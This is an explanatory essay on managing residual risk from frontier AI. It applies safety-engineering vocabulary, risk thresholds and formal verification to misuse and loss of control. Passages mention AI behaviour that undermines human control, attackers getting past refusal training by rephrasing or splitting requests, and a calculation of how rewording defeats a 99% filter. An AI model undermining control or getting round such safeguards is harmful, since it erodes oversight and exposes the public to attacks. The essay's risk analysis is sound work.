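# Managing residual risk from frontier AI versus claiming that it is safe

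## What risk, residual risk and "safe" mean

Residual risk is the risk that remains after people take measures to reduce it. The term comes from safety engineering, where nobody expects this risk to be zero. A nuclear plant with every protection in place, for example, still has some chance of a radioactive spill. Governments, companies and researchers now also apply the term to frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software or answering biology questions, whereas older AI systems typically did one thing.

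The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for model size or computing power, so the category changes as the technology improves. The definition also covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

Debate about severe harm from frontier AI centres on biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The biological concern is that a model could help someone with little training make a weapon. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out. By July 2026, several developers' tests no longer ruled out a "high" level of biological misuse risk, according to Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues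 (2026) in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Other developers were then about to release similarly capable models for anyone to download.

AI misuse has progressed further in cyberattacks. Anthropic reported that attackers had used one of its Claude models for a largely automated series of attacks in 2025. Casper and colleagues add that newer models have increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, which helps whichever side gets to the flaws first, attackers or defenders.

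Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that systems at that time lacked the capabilities for it. Some months later, Casper and colleagues described AI behaviour that undermines control as both a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning. How such a catastrophe would start is still poorly understood.

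### The vocabulary

The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, are worldwide federations of national standards bodies. They wrote the guide for committees that draft safety standards for products and systems of every kind, and confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025. The table gives its main terms, with the biological case as an illustration.

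| Term | Meaning | In the biological case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | People fall ill |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model can give expert help with dangerous pathogens |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | An attacker obtains working instructions |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | The chance of an attack with the model's help, together with the toll |
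| Risk reduction measure | Any action or means that removes a hazard or lowers a risk | A filter that blocks dangerous answers |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once such measures are in place | Attacks by people who get past the filter |
| Tolerable risk | The level of risk that people accept in a given context, in the light of society's current values | A level that somebody has to set |
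| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | Residual risk no higher than that level |

ISO/IEC treat "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" as synonyms. The risk before any safeguard is in place is called inherent risk, which is easy to confuse with "inherently safe design", Guide 51's term for safeguards built into the design. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply these definitions to frontier AI with little change. In their view, a threat model, AI researchers' term for an account of how a particular harm could come about, seems much the same as a hazardous event.

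The probability of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. A developer can therefore lower a risk without changing the model's abilities, for instance by restricting who may use it. A government can lower the same risk by getting better at containing outbreaks.

Guide 51 contains no formula for combining probability with severity. Multiplying them gives 0.01 expected deaths for both a 1-in-1,000 chance of ten deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a thousand, but many people would not treat those two risks alike. Multiplication stops being useful in the most extreme cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model carried even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity would appear to be infinite.

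ISO 31000, a general standard on managing risk in organisations, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prioritise Guide 51 for frontier AI because they consider the main objective there to be protecting human life and physical integrity.

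### Reducing a risk until it is tolerable

ISO/IEC recommend that designers assess and reduce risk in a loop. The designer first works out who will use the product, whom else it may affect and how people will use it, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses that the supplier did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. The designer then lists the hazards, from installation to disposal, estimates the risk from each, and compares it with the tolerable level. Where the risk is too high, the designer adds a measure and estimates again, until the risk is tolerable. The repetition matters because a measure against one risk can create another. Having few accidents, or none, does not necessarily mean that the risk is low.

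Judging whether a residual risk is tolerable requires first setting a tolerable level. Some industries set it as a number. ISO/IEC only list factors to consider: society's values, the balance between the ideal of absolute safety and what is achievable, what the product has to do, and cost. They also call for reviewing the level as technology and knowledge improve, so a risk that was tolerable ten years ago may not be tolerable now.

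For frontier AI, problems arise well before that comparison. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and what tools and software they connect to it. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Researchers also disagree about which hazards to list. Some consider only catastrophes, which one group defined as causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues question this restriction using the example of goal misspecification, in which the objective that developers train into a system differs from what they want. They ask whether it becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. Under Guide 51's definitions, it is a hazard from the start because any potential source of harm counts, and the size of the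 harm is considered later, when severity is estimated. Leaving smaller harms off the list limits the scope of a developer's analysis but doesn't show that those harms are tolerable.

Feakins and colleagues also outline a pass through the loop for a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The ability comes from the training data, which is too vast for developers to clean completely. So they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, to make it refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still get through. The developers then add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, but some risk remains. The training on ratings may also have made the model more inclined to flatter its users, a new risk that the developers have to reduce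 or accept.

ISO/IEC tell designers to reduce risk first through inherently safe design, then through guards and protective devices, and last through information for users. Designers may not simply pick the cheapest measure, or use a warning label in place of a guard or a better design. ISO/IEC give this order because protection built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas experience shows that even well-designed guards can fail, that people bypass them, and that users may ignore instructions.

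The ranking is useful for AI, though it does not transfer perfectly. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is probably the closest thing to safe design, and Casper and colleagues describe it as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model after its release for download. Filters on questions and answers are guards, and a usage policy is information for users. Training a model to refuse is harder to classify, because it changes the model itself but often fails the way a guard does. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. If developers cannot fully clean the data, much of the protection has to come from measures that safety engineers rank lower.

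### A lighter that some children can light

A cigarette lighter can meet Guide 51's definition of safety and still carry residual risk. It has to produce a flame, so the designer cannot remove the hazard. Before the United States regulated the risk to children, those under five who played with lighters caused more than 5,000 house fires a year. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, estimated that these fires killed about 150 people annually. Its commissioners voted 3 to 0 to require that most lighters be child-resistant. They expected the rule to prevent about 100 of those deaths a year, leaving about 50.

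The test allows some children to operate the lighter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for cigarette lighters* (2011), a lighter must resist operation by at least 85% of a panel of children. If the result from a first panel of 100 is close, the laboratory tests a second, and under CPSC guidance the design passes if no more than 30 of the 200 children work the test lighter.

The rule took effect in July 1994. CPSC figures show that deaths in fires started by children playing with lighters fell from 230 that year to 130 in 1998. Children under five accounted for 170 of the deaths in 1994 and 40 in 1998, while the remaining deaths rose from 60 to 90. Factors other than the rule may have contributed to the overall fall.

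If the commission's threshold represents what American society tolerates, a lighter that passes is safe in Guide 51's sense with respect to small children, even though some of them can still light it. Passing doesn't cover other hazards. The CPSC also received 256 reports of lighters that malfunctioned or failed, including three deaths, and later took a first step towards a mandatory standard for those faults.

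### The word "safe"

The American rule uses the term "child-resistant" for these lighters, so a buyer can tell what the mechanism is for. ISO/IEC recommend this kind of wording. They observe that the public often understands "safe" as protected from all hazards, which they call a misunderstanding because some risk is inherent in every product. They advise against using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives where the words add no useful information, because readers are likely to take them as an assurance that there is no risk. For example, they recommend "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor covering" instead of "safe floor covering".

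The AI equivalent would be something like "refused 95% of the requests for help with pathogens in our tests". That is clumsier than "safe", but it prompts readers to ask which requests were tested and what happened with the other 5%.

ISO/IEC formally defines "safe" in terms of tolerable risk, but its passage on everyday usage describes the word as meaning protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. A product can protect people from every recognised hazard and still carry an intolerable risk if there is a hazard that nobody has noticed. ISO's general vocabulary of risk, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged, includes a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. The unidentified part is presumably small for lighters, after decades of fires, but it could be large for frontier AI, since new capabilities sometimes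 emerge unpredictably and, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the inner workings of the models remain poorly understood.

Bengio and colleagues define the safety of an AI system differently, as the property of being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. This definition is based on probability and doesn't mention severity or whether anyone accepts the risk. A model with a very small chance of contributing to a pandemic could count as safe under this definition and unsafe under Guide 51, so two people may agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is safe.

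### Who owns the remainder

Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Risk managers call that person or body the risk owner, defined in the Bureau of Indian Standards text as whoever has the accountability and authority to manage the risk. The owner can accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety-critical industries, developers who prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, also have to document what they did about residual risks.

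In the Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary, accepting a risk is an informed decision, and accepted risks stay subject to monitoring and review. Nobody can make an informed decision about the unidentified part of residual risk, so an owner who accepts the known part has not accepted all of the residual risk, although everyone is exposed to all of it.

The risk owner is often not the person who would get hurt. Commissioners decided how much risk from lighters was acceptable, but it is families who live with the fires. Feakins and colleagues say frontier AI developers act as risk owners, mostly implicitly, when they release a model along with documents on its risks and safeguards. They also say that regulators and users, as well as developers, need to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate.

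The two vocabularies differ on whose willingness to bear risk counts. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, risk tolerance is the readiness of an organisation or other interested party to bear residual risk in pursuit of its objectives. ISO/IEC base tolerable risk on society's values. A company may be ready to run a risk that society has never accepted, and most of the losses from a pandemic or large cyberattack would fall on people outside the company.

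## Four claims: the risk is reduced, bounded, accepted or absent

A developer that describes a model's biological risk as "addressed" could mean that a safeguard has lowered the risk, that the risk is below some limit, that someone has decided to accept the remaining risk, or that the harm cannot happen. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. Writing out each claim in full makes them easier to tell apart.

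| Claim | Full form | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | Safeguard M lowers the risk of harm H by a factor k | The risk falls by less than k, or not at all |
| Bounded | Under conditions D, the probability of H over a stated period is below p, with confidence c | Conditions D hold and the probability is p or more |
| Accepted | Party A judges the remaining risk of H tolerable | A never made that judgement, or has withdrawn it |
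| Absent | H cannot happen | A single case of H |

The conditions in a bounded claim describe the system and its surroundings, including the model version, who can use it and which safeguards are operating. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch such a claim. For illustration, they define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer would then argue that its model stays below this level when anyone with a free account can use it online and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. They call a system "safe enough" if it poses no unacceptable risk, so a model with a one-in-twenty-million chance of causing such an event each year would qualify, although the event could still happen.

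### Which claims follow from which

A harm that cannot happen has a probability below any positive limit, but showing that a risk is reduced, bounded or accepted does not show that it is absent. A positive probability divided by 100 is still positive, and a probability below one in a million may still be one in two million. Accepting a risk presupposes that some risk remains. Even if a risk is 100 times lower than it was, below a well-supported limit and acceptable to everyone exposed to it, the harm can still happen without anyone having made a mistake.

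A risk can be bounded without being reduced. A model that knows too little biology to help an attacker poses little biological risk even without safeguards, and developers have often relied on this argument for their weaker models.

A risk can also be reduced without being bounded. If the inherent risk is R and a safeguard lowers it by a factor k, the residual risk is R/k, which someone who knows k but not R cannot calculate. Knowing that R is at most U is enough to limit the residual risk to U/k, but someone still has to establish U. If R is a probability, the only limit that needs no evidence is 1, so a hundredfold reduction guarantees only that the residual risk is at most 1%. That is 100,000 times the level in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

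Accepting a risk does not change its size, and transferring it, for example by buying insurance, does not by itself reduce harm. Ziosi and colleagues therefore exclude both from what they call risk mitigation.

### A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests before they reach the model. Each dangerous request that the model answers has a one-in-a-million chance, independent of the others, of leading to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer doesn't know whether people send 200 dangerous requests a year or a million.

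| | Low volume | High volume |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests per year | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Requests that get past the filter | 2 | 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one attack per year, without the filter | 0.02% | 63% |
| Chance of at least one attack per year, with the filter | 0.0002% | 1% |

The filter reduces the risk in both columns, cutting the expected number of attacks by a factor of 100. At high volume, however, the chance of at least one attack falls only about 64-fold, because some years without the filter would have had more than one attack. Anyone who claims that the risk is reduced therefore has to say which measure has fallen.

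Nobody can tell from the 99% figure which column the developer is in. The high-volume risk with the filter is about 50 times the low-volume risk without it, so a guarded model can be far more dangerous than an unguarded one that few people try to misuse.

To bound the risk, the developer needs a limit on every quantity in the calculation. If people send at most a million dangerous requests a year, the filter blocks at least 99% of them, and each answered request has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack, then the yearly chance of an attack is at most 1%. Confidence in the bound should depend on the tests and estimates behind those three limits. If the other two limits stayed the same, lowering the bound to less than one in ten million would require fewer than ten dangerous requests a year.

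If each differently worded version of a request independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who sends 69 versions has about an even chance of getting at least one through. So a filter that blocks 99% of requests may stop far fewer than 99% of the people who send them. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, which would probably improve their odds.

Suppose the company's board now weighs the 1% risk against the model's value for vaccine research and votes to release the model. The board has accepted the risk, which is still 1%. If it voted believing that the volume was low, it accepted a risk about 5,000 times smaller than the real one. Another board with the same figures might reject even the low-volume risk.

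The example doesn't support the claim that an attack with the model's help cannot happen, because two requests a year get through even at low volume. Ten years without an attack wouldn't establish the claim either, since that would be likely in both columns, with a probability of more than 99.99% at low volume and about 90% at high volume. The developer could make the claim true by deleting every copy of the model, but that would also eliminate all its benefits.

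### Stolen weights, other people's risks and new versions

A model's weights are the numbers that result from its training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. Suppose the filter works exactly as the developer claims, but a thief copies the weights. The filter runs on the developer's servers, so the thief's copy doesn't have one. The 1% bound applies only to people who use the model through the developer's interface, so it may still be correct for them, but it doesn't cover the thief. Buhl and colleagues accordingly list who can access a model, and how, among the key elements of the setting that a developer's case covers.

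A bound that covers theft has to include both the chance of theft and the risk once the weights are stolen. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals the weights, and the stolen copy then receives a million dangerous requests with no filter. The overall chance of an attack rises from 1% to about 4%. Improving the filter to block 99.9% of dangerous requests would only reduce it to a little over 3%, because most of the remaining risk comes from theft. The developer would do better to spend its money on security than on the filter.

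The second difficult case is acceptance, because the people who accept a risk are often not the ones it would hurt, as with the lighters. "The risk has been accepted" leaves out who accepted it and on whose behalf, so the full form of the claim names a party. Whether a company has any right to accept such a risk for others is a political question that no one can settle with numbers.

Finally, a bound can go out of date. If a developer trains its model further, the old measurements may no longer describe it. The model can also become more capable with its weights unchanged, because people find better ways to prompt it or build better tools around it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for this with a buffer that covers a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, as well as a certain amount of further training. Once the buffer runs out, the developer must prepare a new case.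 A developer that keeps quoting the old figure after that has no current bound, even if the risk has not risen. Any decision to accept the risk based on that figure should also be reviewed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A system can pass any number of tests and still fail the next one. A mathematical proof can cover every case, so it is the obvious way to try to show that a harm cannot happen. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must or must not do, and then prove that the program meets it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025 edition) calls the result a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance of this kind about how frontier systems behave.

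In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a family of approaches, which they called guaranteed safe AI, to provide that assurance. It has three components:

- A world model, which represents in mathematical form what happens in the world when the AI acts.
- A safety specification, which sets out just as precisely which of those effects are allowed.
- A verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection by others, that the AI keeps to the specification as long as the world model is accurate.

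One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would describe what a given DNA sequence could do, and the specification would set a maximum risk of harmful use. The machine could refuse any sequence that came without a proof that it met the specification. An AI might propose the sequences without anyone having to trust it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

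In cases like this, the proposal aims to prove a ceiling on risk, which is a bounded claim and leaves some risk in place. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British government programme that develops these methods, Ammann likewise gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. Two of the 2024 co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had earlier gone further and made a claim of absence, arguing that an AI cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is. Tegmark's policy proposal in the talk *Provably Safe AI* is more modest. It would outlaw artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, unless it came with at least quantitative safety bounds, which the law already requires for drugs.

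### The objection and the reply

Critics object that a proof covers only what somebody has specified and modelled. For instance, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This let them rule out certain design errors but not a defective transistor, and they did not try to prove that the rover would land.

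Living things are far harder to model than a landing computer. To certify a DNA sequence as harmless, a verifier would need a model of what the sequence does in human bodies. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the DNA proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

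Similar difficulties arise within computing. A programmer can prove that a program does what its owner wants. To prove that it will never set off an unknown flaw in somebody else's server, the programmer would also need the code of every server the program might reach and a definition of every harmful use of ordinary commands. Someone also has to check that the proof applies to the real machine. Ammann notes that outsiders need good reason to trust that a proof is about the system in question and not some other system.

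Dalrymple and co-authors anticipated part of this objection. They wanted world models to represent uncertainty, including the kind that nobody can express as a probability. They also acknowledged that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that researchers must learn from observation.

Omohundro has since replied more fully that engineers can design new systems with a proof in mind, so they don't have to verify whatever system they are handed. Physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design. Omohundro is mainly concerned with infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak signals, and aims to prove that adversaries of a specified type cannot break specified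 safety conditions.

This is a good answer for things that people build from scratch. It is much weaker for human bodies, which nobody designed for verification, and for adversaries outside the specified type. It also suits frontier models poorly, because their behaviour comes from training and no engineer writes it down. In 2024, an Anthropic researcher sketching possible safety cases thought it "probably infeasible" to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically, and aimed instead for an argument that others could check, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

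The British programme, funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved towards infrastructure. It originally aimed partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named the leading candidate for a first demonstration as a formally verified firewall that would protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control depend on.

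### Proofs have become cheap

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most projects. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. AI agents can now write the proofs, and a separate program called a proof checker examines each one. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI has to try again.

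The savings in human effort are large. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified an entire small operating-system kernel, xv6, with the help of Claude Code agents. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, which no person had to read because software checked the proof. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a verified translation of a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from one proof language to another. The translation took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

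Lim and colleagues report that OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and Theorem, produced proofs for 239 entry points across 123 ordinary open-source libraries. An entry point is a place where a test program feeds data into a library. The project's agents also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes and that random testing would be unlikely to reach.

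Agents still have trouble with some large projects. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write and verify whole collections of code, found that the unsolved tasks often involve properties that several parts of a program must maintain together. The agents tend to prove each statement separately instead of building the shared set of intermediate results they need.

### The specification remains

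*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. OSS-Verify takes its specifications from existing test programs, and a typical one here would open the stream, read once and close it. An agent could correctly prove that this program does not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes.

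The library still contains a bug. Before each read, it limits the request to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains. Suppose a stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, which the library's rules allow. The second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end of the data. The proof is valid, but it applies only to programs that read once, so a "verified" label would mislead anyone whose program reads more than once.

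Lim and colleagues propose proving a broader statement that covers every permitted sequence of calls. They have written specifications of this kind for 29 libraries and, because the proofs are harder, released them as challenges. They think the main bottleneck is now deciding what to prove, where it used to be finding the proof.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich say what their theorem omits. It establishes, for example, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of several listed errors, but a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. They checked that the kernel does produce output by running it. They have not yet proved that one program cannot leak data to another, which many people would expect of a "verified" operating system.

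The software underneath a verified program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break a compression program that had a proof of correctness in the Lean proof language. More than 100 million test runs found no memory errors in the program itself, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proof relied on. They also found a way to crash the program, which no specification had ruled out.

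Kleppmann regards the shift to specifications as progress, because writing one is much easier than writing a proof by hand. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software built by AI agents, similarly identifies a specification that doesn't match the published standard as the largest remaining risk, and finds that human review and standard tests caught errors that the proofs had missed. That approach depends on having a standard to compare with. Cryptographic software has detailed standards, but no equivalent exists for a model that must help biologists and refuse attackers.

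Verification also has a theoretical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that for any fixed, sound proof system, some cases contain too much information to certify, however much computing power is available. This limit probably matters less in practice than the difficulty of specification, because engineers can often choose simpler designs, as Omohundro recommends.

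A specification can also include a decision about acceptable risk. If it requires the probability of harm to stay below p, someone has to choose p, and a proof that the system meets the requirement is no reason to think that p is low enough. How to make this choice, and how the people affected can have a legitimate say in it, are open problems in Ammann's programme.

A developer might be able to prove that every request passes through the biology filter before it reaches the model, and that no request can crash the filter. Verified server software could make the weights harder to steal. But to prove that no dangerous request gets through, the developer would first need a mathematical definition of a dangerous request, and a student and an attacker may ask the same question about growing a bacterium.

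## How much remaining risk is acceptable

Safety regulators have set levels of acceptable risk for decades, but they express these levels in different ways. Some cap the yearly chance of death for any one person, some limit how often a large accident may happen, and others compare a new technology with an older one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found no good general guidance on choosing such limits. Most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few seem to have weighed costs and benefits systematically.

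### The British bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the upper boundary at a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public put at risk by an activity that benefits society as a whole. HSE treats risks above these boundaries as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Risks below one in a million per year are "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

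HSE justifies the lower boundary by comparing it with everyday risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person has about a 1-in-100 chance of dying in any given year, so an extra one in a million makes very little difference, and people accept risks of about that size when they use gas or electricity. The upper limits come from the activities that are hardest to control, and the risks in most industries are well below them. In 1999/2000, for instance, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work.

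The ALARP condition goes back to a 1949 court case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. As HSE interprets the ruling, a company may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The company's ability to pay is irrelevant. HSE has no formula for what counts as grossly disproportionate, but it expects companies facing a higher risk to go to more expense and trouble for the same reduction in risk.

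HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, gives figures that show how the test can work. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that a required safety measure could cost up to ten times its benefit. Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would save an average of 0.005 lives a year, worth £8,250. If the limit were ten times the benefit, the company would have to install the valve if it cost up to £82,500 a year.

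Critics say that ALARP is vague, leads to excessive caution and stifles innovation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in 2026 to drop the equivalent phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation protection rules. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, report that the NRC was responding to criticism that the requirements were no longer reasonable. In Britain, HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

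### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk does little to limit the risk of a disaster. A chemical plant could pose a tiny risk to each of its neighbours and still be able to kill hundreds of them in a single accident. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, under which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year.

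The figure comes from a political decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE had studied the industrial installations. Parliament discussed HSE's reports, and after improvements to the site, ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

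HSE's chemical guidance extended the limit to other death tolls by assuming that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The yearly limit for an accident that kills at least N people is then 1 in 100N, or 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths and 1 in 100 million for a million deaths. Other regulators have chosen very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

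Regulators and their advisers also disagree about whether a large accident should count for more than its death toll. HSE has said that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. In 1980, American nuclear advisers proposed a mild weighting for this aversion, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. Applied as an exponent to the number of early deaths, it makes 1,000 such deaths in one accident count as about 4,000. In its later chemical guidance, HSE preferred to use expected deaths without extra weighting, because researchers had questioned such weightings.

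In practice, the British limit is less strict than it appears. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) estimates that about 50 of the country's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceed it. Under the chemical guidance, HSE's policy was not to force companies to reduce a risk that was a problem only because many people might die at once.

### Nuclear power, aircraft, trains and ships

American regulators licensed the first nuclear plants without directly asking how safe was safe enough. They did not quantify the residual risk they were accepting, and no method for doing so existed until 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals. The committee proposed a trial set the next year, and the NRC adopted its final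 policy in 1986.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals by comparing the risk from a nuclear plant with the risks its neighbours already face. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, for example, the first goal limits the risk from reactor accidents to 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether it needs new general requirements for plants.

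The 1980 proposal also compared nuclear power with coal, then the main alternative. Pollution from a coal plant was thought to kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, which was the lowest estimate for coal, and set a goal of fewer than two.

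The committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for a large-scale melting of the fuel. It doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that the frequency was much lower, because sabotage, earthquakes and several failures at once were all possible. It therefore proposed a separate limit on large releases of radioactive material after a melt. Deliberate attackers create the same difficulty for AI developers, who also have much less operating experience.

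In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The usual derivation starts from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with aircraft systems causing roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

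A per-hour risk limit is hard to apply to AI because many copies of one model can run at once. At one catastrophe per billion hours, a single copy running all year would have about a 1-in-114,000 chance of causing one. A million copies running all year would cause almost nine on average.

European transport regulation, including rail, uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system must introduce no more risk than the best existing one. This avoids choosing an absolute number, and it works reasonably well when the old system has a long record that people accept. Frontier AI has no such predecessor. If each model only has to match the previous one, nobody ever asks whether the first was acceptable. Judging AI by marginal risk, the risk a system adds to some baseline, has the same problem.

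Cost-benefit analysis, the most flexible of these methods, compares an activity's expected harms with its benefits. Maritime regulators use a version based on aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI because revenue may not capture benefits such as basic scientific discoveries. It would also be strange to let a developer impose more risk on the public because its product sold well.

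### The 50-death limit applied to AI

If an AI model were treated like one of HSE's industrial sites, its chance of contributing decisively to an event that kills at least 50 people could be at most 1 in 5,000 per year. Now suppose that ten developers each have one model, or five models, exactly at this limit, and that the events are independent.

| | Chance of at least one event per year | Chance over ten years |
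|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 0.2% |
| Ten developers with one model each | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 2% |
| Ten developers with five models each | 1% (1 in 100) | 9.5% |

Every model in the table complies with the limit, but the total risk in the last row is 50 times the risk from one model. For ten developers with one model each to keep their combined risk at 1 in 5,000, each would have to stay below about 1 in 50,000, and an eleventh developer would lower that limit for all of them.

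The result depends heavily on what counts as one activity. For chemical sites, HSE assesses together all the manufacturing and storage units that one company controls in one location, so a company can't gain a larger allowance by dividing its plant into smaller units. The limit doesn't specify whether the equivalent for AI would be a model, everything a developer offers, or the whole industry.

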